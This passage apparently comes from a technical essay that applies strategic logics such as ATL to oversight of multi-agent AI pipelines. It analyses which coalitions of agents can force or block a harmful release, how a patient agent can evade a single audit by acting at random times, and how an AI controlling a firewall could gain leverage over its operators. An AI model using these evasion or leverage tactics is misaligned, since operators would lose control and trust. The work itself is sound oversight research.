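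Some of these searches are trivial because a coalition keeps its powers when more agents join it. If there are at least five agents, testing the coalition of all agents is enough to find out whether any coalition of five or more can force p. If the full coalition can't, no smaller one can. An upper limit on size makes the search harder, as does a rule that excludes certain agents only if some other agent joins, because no single permitted coalition then contains all the others.

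Catta and colleagues also wrote a program that lists every coalition matching the user's description and tests each one with MCMAS, a widely used checker for strategic formulas. They tried it on a railway gate with a controller and up to ten trains, where the outcome was a train getting through the gate. With ten trains, 1,023 coalitions could force this outcome, and finding them all took 382 seconds. The minimal forcing coalitions are the ten that consist of the controller and one train. The other 1,013 are the same coalitions with more trains added. Limiting the search to coalitions of at most two members reduced the time to 12 seconds.

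Testing the coalition of all the agents took 0.19 seconds. The full search took 382 seconds mainly because eleven agents form 2,048 coalitions. With 20 trains there would be about two million coalitions, and the full search would take more than four days even if each test still took 0.19 seconds.

A search that checks coalitions from smallest to largest can skip any that contains one already found to work. This helps a lot if the minimal coalitions are small, as they are at the railway gate, but less if the outcome takes many agents. For instance, if any 10 of 20 agents can force an outcome and no 9 can, there are 184,756 minimal forcing coalitions, and even listing them takes a lot of work.

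In that example, though, the agents are interchangeable, so the list reduces to one number. The same simplification could make the 1,000-agent Fermat team manageable. If the 999 helpers all have the same powers, we can describe a coalition by whether it includes the lead agent and how many helpers it has, which leaves 2,000 cases. Adding helpers never reduces a coalition's power, so a binary search can find the smallest sufficient number of helpers in about ten tests with the lead agent and ten without.

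### How the cost grows

The time needed to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the number of transitions, but Alur and colleagues show that the worst-case time for ATL\* is doubly exponential. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ already exceeds four billion at n = 5.

ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, whereas ATL\* allows any combination. For example, ATL\* can express that an agent has a strategy to ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. An algorithm that checks this has to track which parts of the condition a run has met so far, usually by translating the condition into an automaton, a machine that reads the run one state at a time. The automaton can be enormous even for a fairly short formula. The formulas about harmful changes going live can be written in ATL.

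Even for ATL, the favourable result depends on how the modeller writes down the game. An explicit model lists the next state for every joint action, so its size grows exponentially with the number of agents who choose at once. With 20 reviewers instead of two, the pending state would need 1,048,576 rows instead of four, although it would still lead only to approved or idle.

A more compact description is often possible. Laroussinie and colleagues study models that give the next state by a list of conditions, which the algorithm reads in order. However many reviewers there are, two lines are enough: if anyone approves, go to approved; otherwise, go to idle. Checking these models can still be hard. To compute a single step, the algorithm must determine whether the coalition has a choice that leads to the target whatever the others choose. With arbitrary conditions, it may have to search a huge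 number of combinations. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can check ATL on such models in polynomial time.

An earlier analysis placed the problem in too low a complexity class. Laroussinie and colleagues traced the error to how its algorithm handled formulas stating that a coalition cannot force an outcome. The algorithm in effect assumed that the other agents could then prevent that outcome, which does not follow when agents choose simultaneously.

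Their work also helps to show when the search over coalitions is a separate problem. If all n agents choose at once in some state, with at least two actions each, the explicit table needs at least 2ⁿ rows for that state. There are no more than 2ⁿ coalitions, so anyone with enough memory for the table can probably try them all. When agents take turns, though, there can be far more coalitions than transitions. A chain of 30 stages, each with its own agent choosing between two actions, has only 60 transitions but more than a billion coalitions. Many AI pipelines look more like this chain, so searching for coalitions is likely to take most of the computation for them.

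### What current tools have handled

Checkers can use binary decision diagrams to avoid listing states one by one. Each diagram stores a whole set of states as a compact network of yes-or-no questions. This is called a symbolic method, and it works well when the set has some regularity.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, measured the difference it makes. Their tool checks ATL\* formulas on an ordinary desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It can treat runs as infinite or as ending in designated final states. Finite runs suit tasks with a deadline. In one test, agents operated a counter, and the tool checked whether a coalition could force the counter to reach its maximum. This is an achievement formula, like ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F live. The table shows their results beside those for the railway gate.

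| Method | Model | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL\*AS, states listed, finite runs | counter | nearly 500,000 states | over 27 hours |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic, finite runs | counter | over 3 million states | under 1.5 hours |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic, finite runs | attacker and two defenders | over 1 million states | under 1 hour |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic, infinite runs | six processes sharing a resource | 257 states | 21 seconds |
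| MCMAS-SL[1G], infinite runs | six processes sharing a resource | 257 states | about 17 hours |
| MCMAS, one run per coalition | controller and ten trains | up to 2,048 coalitions | 382 seconds |

MCMAS-SL[1G] is a version of MCMAS for a logic that includes ATL\*. It was slightly faster than ATL\*AS with two processes but about 2,800 times slower with six. Both tools were solving the same theoretically intractable problem, so the choice of algorithm evidently matters a lot in practice.

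Formula length limited checking more than model size did. On a model with only about 1,000 states, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli checked conditions that required the counter to pass through a list of values in order. Checking time grew steadily up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. At 19 values, every program they used to translate the condition into an automaton ran out of resources.

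The attacker-defender model is the closest of these to an oversight problem. One attacker tries to compromise five servers, and two automated defenders share a budget for monitoring and repairing them. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli looked for the smallest budget that would let the defenders guarantee that a ten-step attack left no lasting breach. It was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule for how the defenders became suspicious. These figures are based on an approximation, because real defenders see only part of what the attacker does, and the exact version of that problem is undecidable for agents with perfect memory. The model instead limits which actions a defender may take at each level of suspicion.

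The release example is far below any of these limits. The published tests are less informative about large teams of AI agents, because their models have many states but few agents. The attacker-defender model has three agents, and the railway gate model has at most eleven.

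## Finding the groups that can block an outcome

The two reviewers in the release system cannot force a harmful change to go live, but they can stop one by rejecting everything. Operators who want to stop an outcome need to find such groups. But "blocking" can mean two things, and a group that blocks in the weaker sense may not be able to guarantee that the outcome never happens.

A coalition C can prevent an outcome p if it has a joint strategy that keeps p from ever occurring, whatever the other agents do. The formula is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G ¬p. C weakly blocks p if A, the group of all agents outside C, cannot force p by themselves. The formula is ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p.

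Every coalition C that can prevent p also weakly blocks it. Two coalitions with no members in common cannot force opposite outcomes, so if C can keep p from ever occurring, the agents outside C cannot force it to occur.

### Two queues and one inspector

The converse is false. Suppose an author must submit a harmful change to one of two queues, and an inspector has time to inspect only one. They choose at the same time. If they choose the same queue, the inspector catches the change; otherwise it gets through.

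The author cannot force the change through, because the inspector might pick the same queue, whichever one the author picks. This means that the inspector weakly blocks the change. But the inspector cannot be sure of stopping it, because the author might use the other queue.

Wang proves the same point with the game of matching pennies, in which two players show heads or tails at the same time. The first player cannot force a match, and the second cannot force a mismatch.

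### When the two meanings coincide

A game is determined for an outcome if, for every coalition, either that coalition can force the outcome or the other agents can prevent it. In a determined game, a coalition that weakly blocks an outcome can also prevent it.

Games in which agents take turns and see every earlier move are determined. If the inspector sees which queue the author has used, the inspector can block the change by checking that queue, and if the author sees the inspector's choice first, the author can force the change through. Taking turns is not enough on its own, because an inspector who moves second without seeing the author's choice still has to guess.

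The backward algorithm for finding forcing coalitions shows why this holds in general. For a coalition A, the algorithm collects all the states from which A can force the outcome. If only one agent has a choice in each remaining state, there are two cases. When that agent is in A, all its actions lead to states outside the collection. When the agent is not in A, at least one of its actions does. Otherwise, the algorithm would have added the state. The agents outside A can therefore keep the system outside the collection forever, so the outcome never occurs.

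The release system does not fit this description exactly, because R1 and R2 choose at the same time in the state pending. But neither needs to know what the other will choose, because approving never hurts a change's chances and rejecting never helps them. A coalition with at least one reviewer can get the change approved. If a coalition has no reviewer, R1 and R2 are both outside it and can reject the change. The system is therefore determined, and the two meanings of blocking coincide.

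The same reasoning applies whenever agents choose simultaneously and each has one action that is best for the outcome and one that is worst for it, whatever the others do. The two-queue example is different because the author's better queue depends on what the inspector does.

### The hitting-set rule

We can work out which groups weakly block an outcome from its minimal forcing coalitions alone. A coalition C weakly blocks the outcome if the agents outside C cannot force it. Those agents can force it exactly when they include every member of some minimal forcing coalition. So C weakly blocks the outcome exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal forcing coalition, which makes C a hitting set for those coalitions.

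In the release system, the minimal forcing coalitions from idle are {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D}. A blocking coalition must include at least one member of each. W and D each belong to both, so either is enough alone, while a coalition with neither needs both R1 and R2. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore {W}, {D} and {R1, R2}. W can also prevent the outcome by never submitting, D by always refusing, and the reviewers by rejecting every change. B belongs to no minimal forcing coalition, so it belongs to no minimal blocking coalition.

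The answer depends on how far the change has got.

| Current state | Minimal forcing coalitions | Minimal blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| idle | {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D} | {W}, {D} and {R1, R2} |
| pending | {R1, D} and {R2, D} | {D} and {R1, R2} |
| approved | {D} | {D} |
| live | the empty coalition | none |

W loses its blocking power as soon as it submits. In the state live, the outcome has already happened, and no group can block it because the empty coalition has no members for a group to contain.

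Giving one agent an extra permission can take blocking power away from another. If R1's credentials also allow deployment, the minimal forcing coalitions from idle are {W, R1} and {W, R2, D}. The minimal blocking coalitions then become {W}, {R1, R2} and {R1, D}. D could previously stop every harmful change alone but now needs R1's help.

In games that are not determined, the rule gives only the coalitions that weakly block. Suppose a second inspector joins the two-queue example, and each inspector picks a queue without seeing the other agents' choices. Only all three agents together can force the change through, so the rule gives each inspector alone as a minimal blocking coalition. But an inspector acting alone still has to guess which queue to pick. To guarantee that the change never gets through, both inspectors have to work together and take one queue each.

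### Blocking in voting games

The rule comes from the study of voting and is older than logics of strategic ability. *The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) defines a simple game as a set of players in which each coalition either wins or loses, and a winning coalition still wins if it gains members. Similarly, a coalition that can force a given outcome from a given state can still force it after gaining members, so the coalitions with this power are the winning coalitions of a simple game.

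Every simple game has a dual, in which a coalition wins exactly when the players outside it lose in the original game. The dual's winning coalitions are therefore the ones that weakly block in the original. The dual of the dual is the original game, so the minimal blocking coalitions determine the minimal forcing ones, and vice versa. In the release system, for example, the minimal blocking coalitions are {W}, {D} and {R1, R2}, and their minimal hitting sets are the minimal forcing coalitions, {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D}.

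Taking the dual also swaps "and" with "or", which makes it quick to find blocking coalitions by hand. A harmful change needs W and D and (R1 or R2), so blocking it takes W or D or (R1 and R2). Extra required steps make blocking easier. If the operators required both approvals, any one of W, D, R1 and R2 could block the change. Alternative routes make blocking harder. If the operators instead added an emergency agent E that could put a change live alone, every blocking coalition would have to include E.

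Authors define "blocking" differently. Valentiner and Volić define a blocking coalition as a losing coalition whose complement also loses. They also say that the winning coalitions of the dual game are exactly the blocking coalitions, which is true only if a blocking coalition may also win. In the release system, 26 of the 32 coalitions weakly block a harmful change, meaning that they can stop it from going live, whether or not they can also force it through. Six of them can force it through, so the stricter definition leaves 20. The looser definition is more useful for oversight because it includes coalitions such as {W, R1, D}, which can do both.

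### What follows from inability

A group weakly blocks an outcome when the other agents cannot force it. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang gives "cannot force" its own logical operator and works out its laws for a single step. These laws show what someone overseeing the agents can conclude after looking for a coalition that can force an outcome and failing to find one.

A coalition that cannot force "p or q" cannot force p and cannot force q, but one that can force neither p nor q individually may still be able to force "p or q". Suppose W, R1 and D can put a harmful change live, but a scheduler outside their coalition decides which of two servers runs it. They cannot choose the server, but they can force the change onto one of the two. An operator who checked each server separately would find no dangerous coalition. It is safer to describe the harmful outcome as broadly as possible, because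 a coalition that cannot force the broad outcome cannot force any of the narrower ones it includes.

Even if a coalition that leaves out some agents cannot force a harm, the harm may still occur. Wang therefore warns that proving a system cannot guarantee harm does not fully establish that it is safe, since some combination of actions may still lead to harm.

### Four kinds of power over an outcome

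A coalition that cannot force an outcome may still be able to prevent it, or it may be unable to do either. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) sorts coalitions into four categories by whether they can force p and whether they can force its opposite. It defines these categories for a single step and suggests extending them to ATL. The last column of the table applies the extended categories to the release system, where p is "a harmful change is live at some time" and the starting state is idle.

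| Can force p | Can force the opposite | Wang's name | Wang's example | Coalitions in the release system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control | a player whose choice alone settles the matter | 6, all with W, D and a reviewer |
| yes | no | positive determination | a monitor who can trigger an emergency shutdown, when other monitors can too | none |
| no | yes | adverse determination | a member of a board whose decisions must be unanimous | 20, including {W} and {R1, R2} |
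| no | no | full inability | one player in matching pennies | 6, including {R1} and {B} |

A coalition that can force an outcome may be unable to block it. In the shutdown example, each monitor can trigger the shutdown, but none can stop another from doing so.

If a coalition has full control, everyone outside it has full inability. Wang proves the converse for determined games: if a coalition has full inability, everyone outside it has full control. In the release system, six coalitions have full control, and the agents outside each one form one of the six coalitions with full inability. For instance, {W, R1, D} has full control, so {R2, B} can neither force a harmful release nor prevent one. The converse fails in matching pennies, where each player alone has full inability and neither has full control.

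### What containment requires

Wang argues that containing an AI system may require full inability, meaning the system can neither force a breach of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) nor ensure that no breach occurs. In Wang's view, a system that can ensure there is no breach might use that power as leverage over its operators.

Full inability doesn't work as a general test of containment, because a perfect sandbox fails it. If no combination of actions leads to a breach, every coalition can trivially guarantee that there is none, and so can the AI system. The AI system therefore does not have full inability, and the sandbox could pass the test only if a breach were possible.

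The release system has the same problem. W cannot force a harmful release alone but can prevent one by never submitting, so W does not have full inability. The operators could change this by adding a second writer who can submit the same harmful changes. W could then no longer prevent a harmful release, so the system would pass the test for W, but it would be less safe because the number of minimal forcing coalitions would rise from two to four.

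Wang's worry about leverage is reasonable in some cases. Suppose an AI system runs the only firewall that protects a company's data from outside attackers. The system can prevent a breach and the staff cannot do so without it, so the system could demand something in return for its protection. This leverage comes from the staff's dependence, so they can remove it by getting their own means of preventing a breach, even if the system can still prevent one too. The system then also cannot force a breach, by the proof that preventing implies weak blocking.

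A better requirement for containment is therefore that trusted agents can prevent the breach without the AI system's help. A perfect sandbox meets this requirement. Wang also recommends combining full inability with powers for trusted supervisors, and acknowledges that full inability alone does not guarantee a good result. But if the supervisors can prevent the breach, it doesn't matter whether the AI system can too.

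Full inability, meaning the AI system can neither bring about an outcome nor prevent it, makes more sense where either power could be harmful. For example, a system that can prevent its own shutdown can escape control, and one that can force its own shutdown can cut off a service that people depend on.

The same difficulty affects Wang's proposed measure of robustness, the size of the smallest coalition that does not have full inability. In the release system this size is one, because W alone can prevent a harmful release, but forcing a harmful release takes three agents. For a harmful outcome, the size of the smallest coalition that can force it is more useful.

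### Guessing at random

In the two-queue example, "cannot force" makes the system sound safer than it is. If the author tosses a coin to choose a queue, the change gets through with probability 1/2, whatever the inspector does. If the author can retry after each failure without penalty, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.999. Even with unlimited tries, the formula for "the author can force the change through" is still false, because the inspector might guess correctly every time.

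De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) analyse a game with the same structure in *Concurrent Reachability Games*. One player throws a snowball at the left or right window of a house, while the other chooses a window to stand behind. If the thrower follows a fixed rule, the other player has a strategy that avoids every snowball. If the thrower instead tosses a coin at the moment of each throw, the other player cannot know the choice in advance, and the thrower eventually scores a hit with probability 1.

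De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty with which a player can reach a target.

| Degree | What the player can guarantee | Rounds needed | Time to compute, by size of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure | reaching the target on every run | at most the number of states | linear |
| almost sure | reaching it with probability 1 | finite on average, with no upper limit | quadratic |
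| limit sure | reaching it with any probability below 1 | no limit, even on average | quadratic |

ATL's "can force" is the first degree. An author with unlimited free tries has the second, and on average needs two tries.

Another snowball game shows how a player can have the third degree of certainty without the second. One player hides behind a hill and wants to run home, while the other has a single snowball and chooses when to throw it. If the first player runs with probability 1 percent in each round, the other has at most a 1 percent chance of throwing in the same round as the run, so the runner gets home with probability at least 99 percent. A smaller probability of running in each round makes success more likely and the wait longer, but the runner can never guarantee success with probability 1.

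An inspector who can audit only once is in the same position as the player with one snowball. With no deadline, a patient agent can act at an unpredictable time, and the audit will almost certainly miss it. A deadline helps the inspector only slightly. If the agent must act within ten rounds, it can pick one at random, and the audit will catch it one time in ten.

Penalties help more than extra inspection does. If the operators remove the author in the two-queue example after the first failed attempt, the probability of success is only 1/2, because the author gets just one try. If they wait until the third failure, it is 7/8. More inspection without a penalty can be weak. If the inspector checks nine of ten queues, a single try succeeds with probability 1/10, but the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is about 65 percent.

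Random choices do not help a coalition in a game where agents take turns and see every move. They do not help in the release system either, because if a coalition cannot force a harmful release, the other agents have a strategy that is certain to prevent it.

For a coalition A that worries the operators, it makes sense to check two formulas, one stating that A can force the outcome and one stating that everyone else can prevent it. If both are false, the result depends on guessing, and the operators need to know the probability of success, the number of tries and the penalty for failure. An earlier version of the work, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Concurrent reachability games* (1998), introduced a logic for this purpose, Randomized ATL. Its formulas can express all three degrees of certainty, and an algorithm can check them in polynomial time.

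### Defenders who disable actions

Agents can block an outcome by choosing among their ordinary actions. Operators can also block one by taking actions away from agents, for example by suspending a credential or closing a network connection. *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (Catta, Leneutre, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) develops a logic for defenders who do this.

In each round, the defenders disable some of the transitions out of the current state, and an attacker then moves along one of those that remain. The disabled transitions return after the attacker's move. Disabling transitions uses resources, and the formula sets a limit n on how much a coalition of defenders may use in each round. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ⁿ G ¬q means that the defenders in C can stay within this limit and keep the attacker from ever reaching a state where q holds.

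The paper applies the logic to an attack on a server. Three security teams each guard one network. Teams 1 and 2 work for one company, and team 3 works for another. The attacker can break into network 1 or network 3, steal credentials there for network 2, and then move from network 2 to the server in network 3. Within its budget, each team can stop only the theft of credentials in its own network.

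The first company's two teams, 1 and 2, cannot prevent the attack without help from the second company, because the attacker can go through network 3. Teams 1 and 3 can, because each closes one of the two routes. A group of defenders has to close every route, just as a blocking coalition has to contain a member of every minimal forcing coalition.

The algorithm is close to the one for ATL and also runs in polynomial time. The difference is that, for a single step, it checks whether the defenders can disable enough transitions within their budget that every remaining one leads into the target set.

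Catta, Leneutre, Malvone and colleagues argue that ATL cannot adequately describe such defences because it assumes a fixed model. This seems too strong for temporary defences. Since the transitions return and the budget resets every round, a modeller could treat "disable these transitions" as an ordinary action of the defenders. In the release system, an operator who can suspend D's credentials would be a sixth agent with a choice in the state approved. The main advantage of the new logic is probably convenience, because the formula includes the budget and the modeller does not have to build it into the game. Related logics add chance (*Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic*, 2024) and real time (*A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models*, 2025).

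Permanent changes are harder to analyse. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) studies a defender whose removals last, so it can close a route long before an attacker gets there. In the paper's example, a security engineer wants to keep a user out of the administration module of a computer system. Two transitions lead into the module from outside, and the engineer can remove both permanently. An algorithm for such games must account for which transitions are gone, and there can be exponentially many combinations. Checking whether a formula holds is PSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

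The same paper covers an accomplice who adds transitions while the defender removes them, much as one administrator might grant permissions while another revokes them. Suppose the engineer in the example has already closed both ways into the module, and the user starts in an error state. Each side has a budget for changes in each round, and some transitions can use more of it than others. With a budget of 2, the engineer can still keep the user out if the accomplice has a budget of 1, but can no longer guarantee this if the accomplice also has 2.

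## Reaching an outcome and keeping it

The formula F live is true even if a harmful change is live for only a moment. A moment is enough to leak a password, but slowly corrupting a database takes longer. A coalition that can make a change live may be unable to keep it live.

In the release system, W, R1 and D can make a harmful change live and restore it three steps after every rollback. But they cannot stop B from rolling it back, so a coalition needs B to keep the change live. Once a change is live, B alone can keep it live or roll it back.

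### Four targets

Achievement and maintenance are two of four targets that a coalition might have. The table gives the minimal forcing coalitions for each.

| Target | Meaning | From idle | From live |
|---|---|---|---|
| F live (achievement) | live at some time | {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D} | the empty coalition |
| GF live (recurrence) | live again and again, without end | {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D} | {B}, {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D} |
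| FG live (persistence) | live forever from some time on | {W, R1, D, B} and {W, R2, D, B} | {B} |
| G live (maintenance) | live now and at every later time | none | {B} |

Each target implies the ones above it, so a coalition that can force one target can also force those above it. No coalition can force G live from the idle state, because no harmful change is live there yet.

A harmful change can do a lot of damage by recurring, even if it doesn't persist. If W, R1 and D resubmit the change after every rollback and B always rolls it back at once, it is live in one step out of four, and B cannot reduce that share without help.

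### Finding who can keep a condition true

For G p, Alur and colleagues start with the p-states, as for F p, but remove states instead of adding them. Each round removes those from which coalition A cannot be sure of staying in the set:

S₀ = the states where p holds

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Pre(A, Sₖ)

Here ∩ means "in both", and Pre(A, Sₖ) is the set of states from which A can force the next state to be in Sₖ. The algorithm stops after the first round that removes no states.

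To check whether {B} can force G live, the algorithm starts with one state, live. B can leave the change in service, which keeps the next state live, so the algorithm removes nothing and stops. B can therefore force G live from live. For {W, R1, D}, the algorithm starts with the same state but removes it in the first round, because B might roll the change back. No states remain, so these three agents cannot force G live from any state.

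The algorithm takes more rounds when the coalition wants to keep harmful changes out of service (G ¬live). The table shows which states the algorithm removes for this goal.

| Round | {R1, R2} | {R1} |
|---|---|---|
| start | idle, pending and approved in the set | idle, pending and approved in the set |
| 1 | removes approved | removes approved |
| 2 | removes nothing, so it stops | removes pending |
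| 3 | | removes idle |

Approved drops out of the set first in both cases because D might deploy. The two reviewers together can still reject everything in pending, so for them idle and pending stay in the set. R1 alone cannot stop R2 from approving, so for R1 pending drops out next, and then idle drops out because W might submit.

The result is the largest set Z that equals the set of p-states in Pre(A, Z), called a greatest fixed point. The state live stays in B's set because it leads back to itself. This circular reasoning is correct for G p, because a run that stays in p-states forever satisfies G p, but it would be a mistake for F p.

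### Recurrence and persistence need ATL\*

GF p and FG p each put two temporal operators after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so in general they need ATL\*.

GF p alone is far easier to check than the hardest ATL\* formulas. Alur and colleagues solve games of this kind with two nested loops. The inner loop finds the set of states from which A can force a visit to a p-state. The outer loop then drops any p-state from which A cannot force the next state to be in that set, and the inner loop runs again with the remaining p-states.

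For {R1, D} and GF live, the inner loop finds pending, approved and live. The outer loop then drops live, because B can return the system to idle, where W might wait forever. That leaves no target, so R1 and D cannot force live to recur from any state, although they can make a pending change live once. If W joins them, the inner loop finds all four states and the outer loop drops nothing, so the three agents can force live to recur from every state.

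Someone with a tool that only handles ATL might try to insert a second ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ between the two operators. This changes the meaning. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p

means that A can reach a point from which A can keep p. If A can do this, A can also force FG p, by following one strategy up to that point and another afterwards. The converse is false.

Suppose B may use its rollback only once, and a harmful change is now live with the rollback unused. W, R1 and D can ensure that a change eventually stays live forever. The change stays if B never rolls it back, and if B does, they resubmit it and B cannot withdraw it again. But if B never uses the rollback, there is no point at which the three can guarantee that the change will stay, since B could still withdraw it in the next step. The ATL formula is therefore false, and an operator who relied on it would miss a coalition that can make a harmful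 change permanent.

The substitute formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p is too weak for recurrence, because it means only that A can always keep the ability to reach p. Suppose D's credentials allow only one deployment, while B can roll back any number of times. W, R1 and D can keep a harmful release possible forever by never deploying, so the formula is true. But they cannot force GF live, because B can roll back their only deployment.

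Recurrence is also useful for stating assumptions about other agents. In the railway example of Alur and colleagues, the train cannot force its way through the gate because the controller might refuse every request. They then add the fairness condition that a controller with infinitely many chances to grant a request does so infinitely often. Under this condition, the train can force its way in by asking again after each refusal. A similar assumption about R1 and R2 would let W and D force a harmful release by resubmitting until a reviewer approves. The assumption is plausible for reviewers that sample their answers at random and have some chance of error each time.

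### Preventing an outcome and ending it

F p fails exactly when G ¬p holds, and G p fails exactly when F ¬p holds. A coalition therefore has to keep p false indefinitely to prevent its achievement, but has to make p false only once to defeat its maintenance. In the release system, the reviewers have to reject every harmful change, while B can make G live false with a single rollback.

This makes prevention much more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the reviewers let through one harmful change in a hundred, D deploys whatever they approve, and their mistakes are independent. After 100 such submissions, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one harmful change has gone live. By contrast, if B forgets to roll back half the time, a live change has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten steps.

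Recurrence and persistence are related in the same way, since FG live fails exactly when the system has no live change infinitely often. B alone can prevent persistence by rolling back every time, but it cannot prevent recurrence alone. From live, the minimal coalitions that can prevent GF live are {B, W}, {B, D} and {B, R1, R2}, because B has to withdraw the current change and the other members have to stop the next one. Operators who respond to an incident with a rollback therefore also need to block the route the change took, for example by suspending D's credentials.

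### What a finite record can establish

All four targets describe infinite runs, but an observer only has a finite record. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give a computer-checked account of what an observer can conclude from such a record. A record confirms a formula if the formula is true for every possible continuation of the run, and refutes it if the formula is false for every one. Otherwise, the record leaves the formula undecided.

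| Target | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| F live | yes, once a harmful change is live | no, one may still go live later |
| G live | no, B may still roll the change back | yes, at the first moment with no live change |
| GF live | no | no |
| FG live | no | no |

No finite record can settle whether GF live is true or whether FG live is true, because after any record a harmful change might stay live forever or never be live again. Both formulas are true in the first case and false in the second.

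The table assumes that any continuation is possible, but someone who knows the system can sometimes rule some out. For instance, if the operators permanently remove every route to deployment before a harmful change goes live, F live is false from then on.

Many ordinary requirements have the same limits. In *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested 97 standard patterns for software requirements. An observer could detect only violations for 40 patterns, only satisfaction for 6, and either for 9. Each of the other 42 had at least one possible record after which no further observation could show whether the requirement was met.

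No finite record can confirm or refute the requirement that whenever a harmful change is live, B eventually withdraws it. Even if B has left a change live for a year, B may still withdraw it tomorrow. If B has to withdraw the change within three steps, a record can show a violation but cannot show that B will always comply. Fairness assumptions have no deadline. Alur and colleagues note that every finite record can continue in a way that satisfies them, so no log of rejections, however long, shows that the reviewers will never give in.

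A completed task is easier to judge. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) checks teams of language-model agents for errors such as an agent reading the same item twice and getting different values. It covers only errors that are either present or absent in a finished history, so its detector can always give a definite answer.

An observer who accepts less than certainty can also draw conclusions about recurrence and persistence. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. The monitor finds the chains that make the observed record most likely and calculates the probability that the formula holds in them. Once a run has visited every state it will ever visit, the monitor always returns true or false.

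These answers are estimates and can change. Suppose a record of the release system shows the states idle, pending, approved, live, live. The only observed move from live is back to live, so the most likely chain stays there forever and the monitor would report FG live as true. If B then rolls the change back, the most likely chain passes through all four states repeatedly, and the monitor would report GF live as true and FG live as false. The assumption of fixed probabilities is also doubtful for agents that can wait before acting. B may leave a change live 100 times because it is waiting for an instruction that arrives at step 101.

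### Checking the logs of language-model agents

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply the three verdicts to agents built on language models. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step of the log and records which basic facts hold. An ordinary program then rewrites the formula into the condition the rest of the run must satisfy.

For example, F live stays F live until a harmful change is live, and then becomes "true". G live stays G live until the first moment when no harmful change is live, and then becomes "false". GF live stays GF live whatever happens, so the program would report "not yet" forever.

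Alamdari and colleagues compared this method with asking a language model to judge the whole log. In three simulated environments, even small models used as labellers detected violations more accurately than the largest models did as judges. Giving them correct labels did not reliably help the judges, which suggests that the judges had trouble following the order of events.

In a separate test on artificial logs, models had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models remained accurate with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they too got worse with distance when the pattern was more complex. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro and the others in the study, so the distances at which models fail have probably changed. A program that follows the formula does not get worse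 with distance, which is useful if W resubmits a change long after a rollback.

The program's verdicts depend on accurate labels, and one step wrongly labelled "live" would permanently confirm F live. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also provide a version that restarts after a violation and keeps checking for more. Operators could use it to count how often harmful changes go live in, say, 1,000 steps. The count would not determine whether GF live holds, but it would show whether the problem keeps coming back.

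### Inferring which goal the agents have

Whether agents that deploy a harmful change will try again depends on the kind of goal they have.

Programmers of software agents already distinguish between goals to reach a state and goals to maintain one. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes agents that choose plans according to their beliefs and goals. Such an agent drops an achievement goal once it has reached the desired state. It keeps a maintenance goal indefinitely and acts to restore the condition whenever it no longer holds. A Mars rover, for example, might have the achievement goal of performing an experiment and the maintenance goal of always having enough charge to return to base.

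Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, add a distinction between reactive and proactive maintenance goals. A rover with a reactive goal refuels after its fuel drops below a threshold, while one with a proactive goal avoids letting it drop that far. They note that almost all agent-programming platforms of the time supported only the reactive kind.

A reactive maintenance goal is weaker than G p because it allows p to fail temporarily. An agent that restores p after every failure makes GF p true. W, R1 and D can therefore meet a reactive goal of keeping a harmful change live, even though they cannot force G live.

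Suppose operators see W submit a harmful change, R1 approve it and D deploy it. Agents that wanted the change to be live once would do this, and so would agents with a reactive goal of keeping it live. The records in these two cases are identical until B rolls the change back. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves more generally that if two cases produce the same observations but only one has a certain property, any monitor relying on those observations will either raise a false alarm or miss a case. Agents with a proactive goal might reveal themselves earlier, for example by trying to get B's credentials revoked before B has done anything.

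After a rollback, agents that only wanted the change to go live once have what they wanted and can stop, while agents that want it to stay live have a reason to resubmit it. Resubmission is therefore evidence of a maintenance goal, but it has other possible explanations.

W might resubmit after a rollback because it does not remember its success. The backward algorithm's strategy for F live has W submit whenever the system is idle. An agent following this rule would resubmit after every rollback, even if its designer wanted the change live only once. To stop after one success, W has to remember it, because the rollback returns the system to its starting state. A language-model agent that begins each session without a record of the last could easily repeat a task it has already completed. W might also resubmit because a tool retries failed releases automatically or because someone has given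 it a new instruction.

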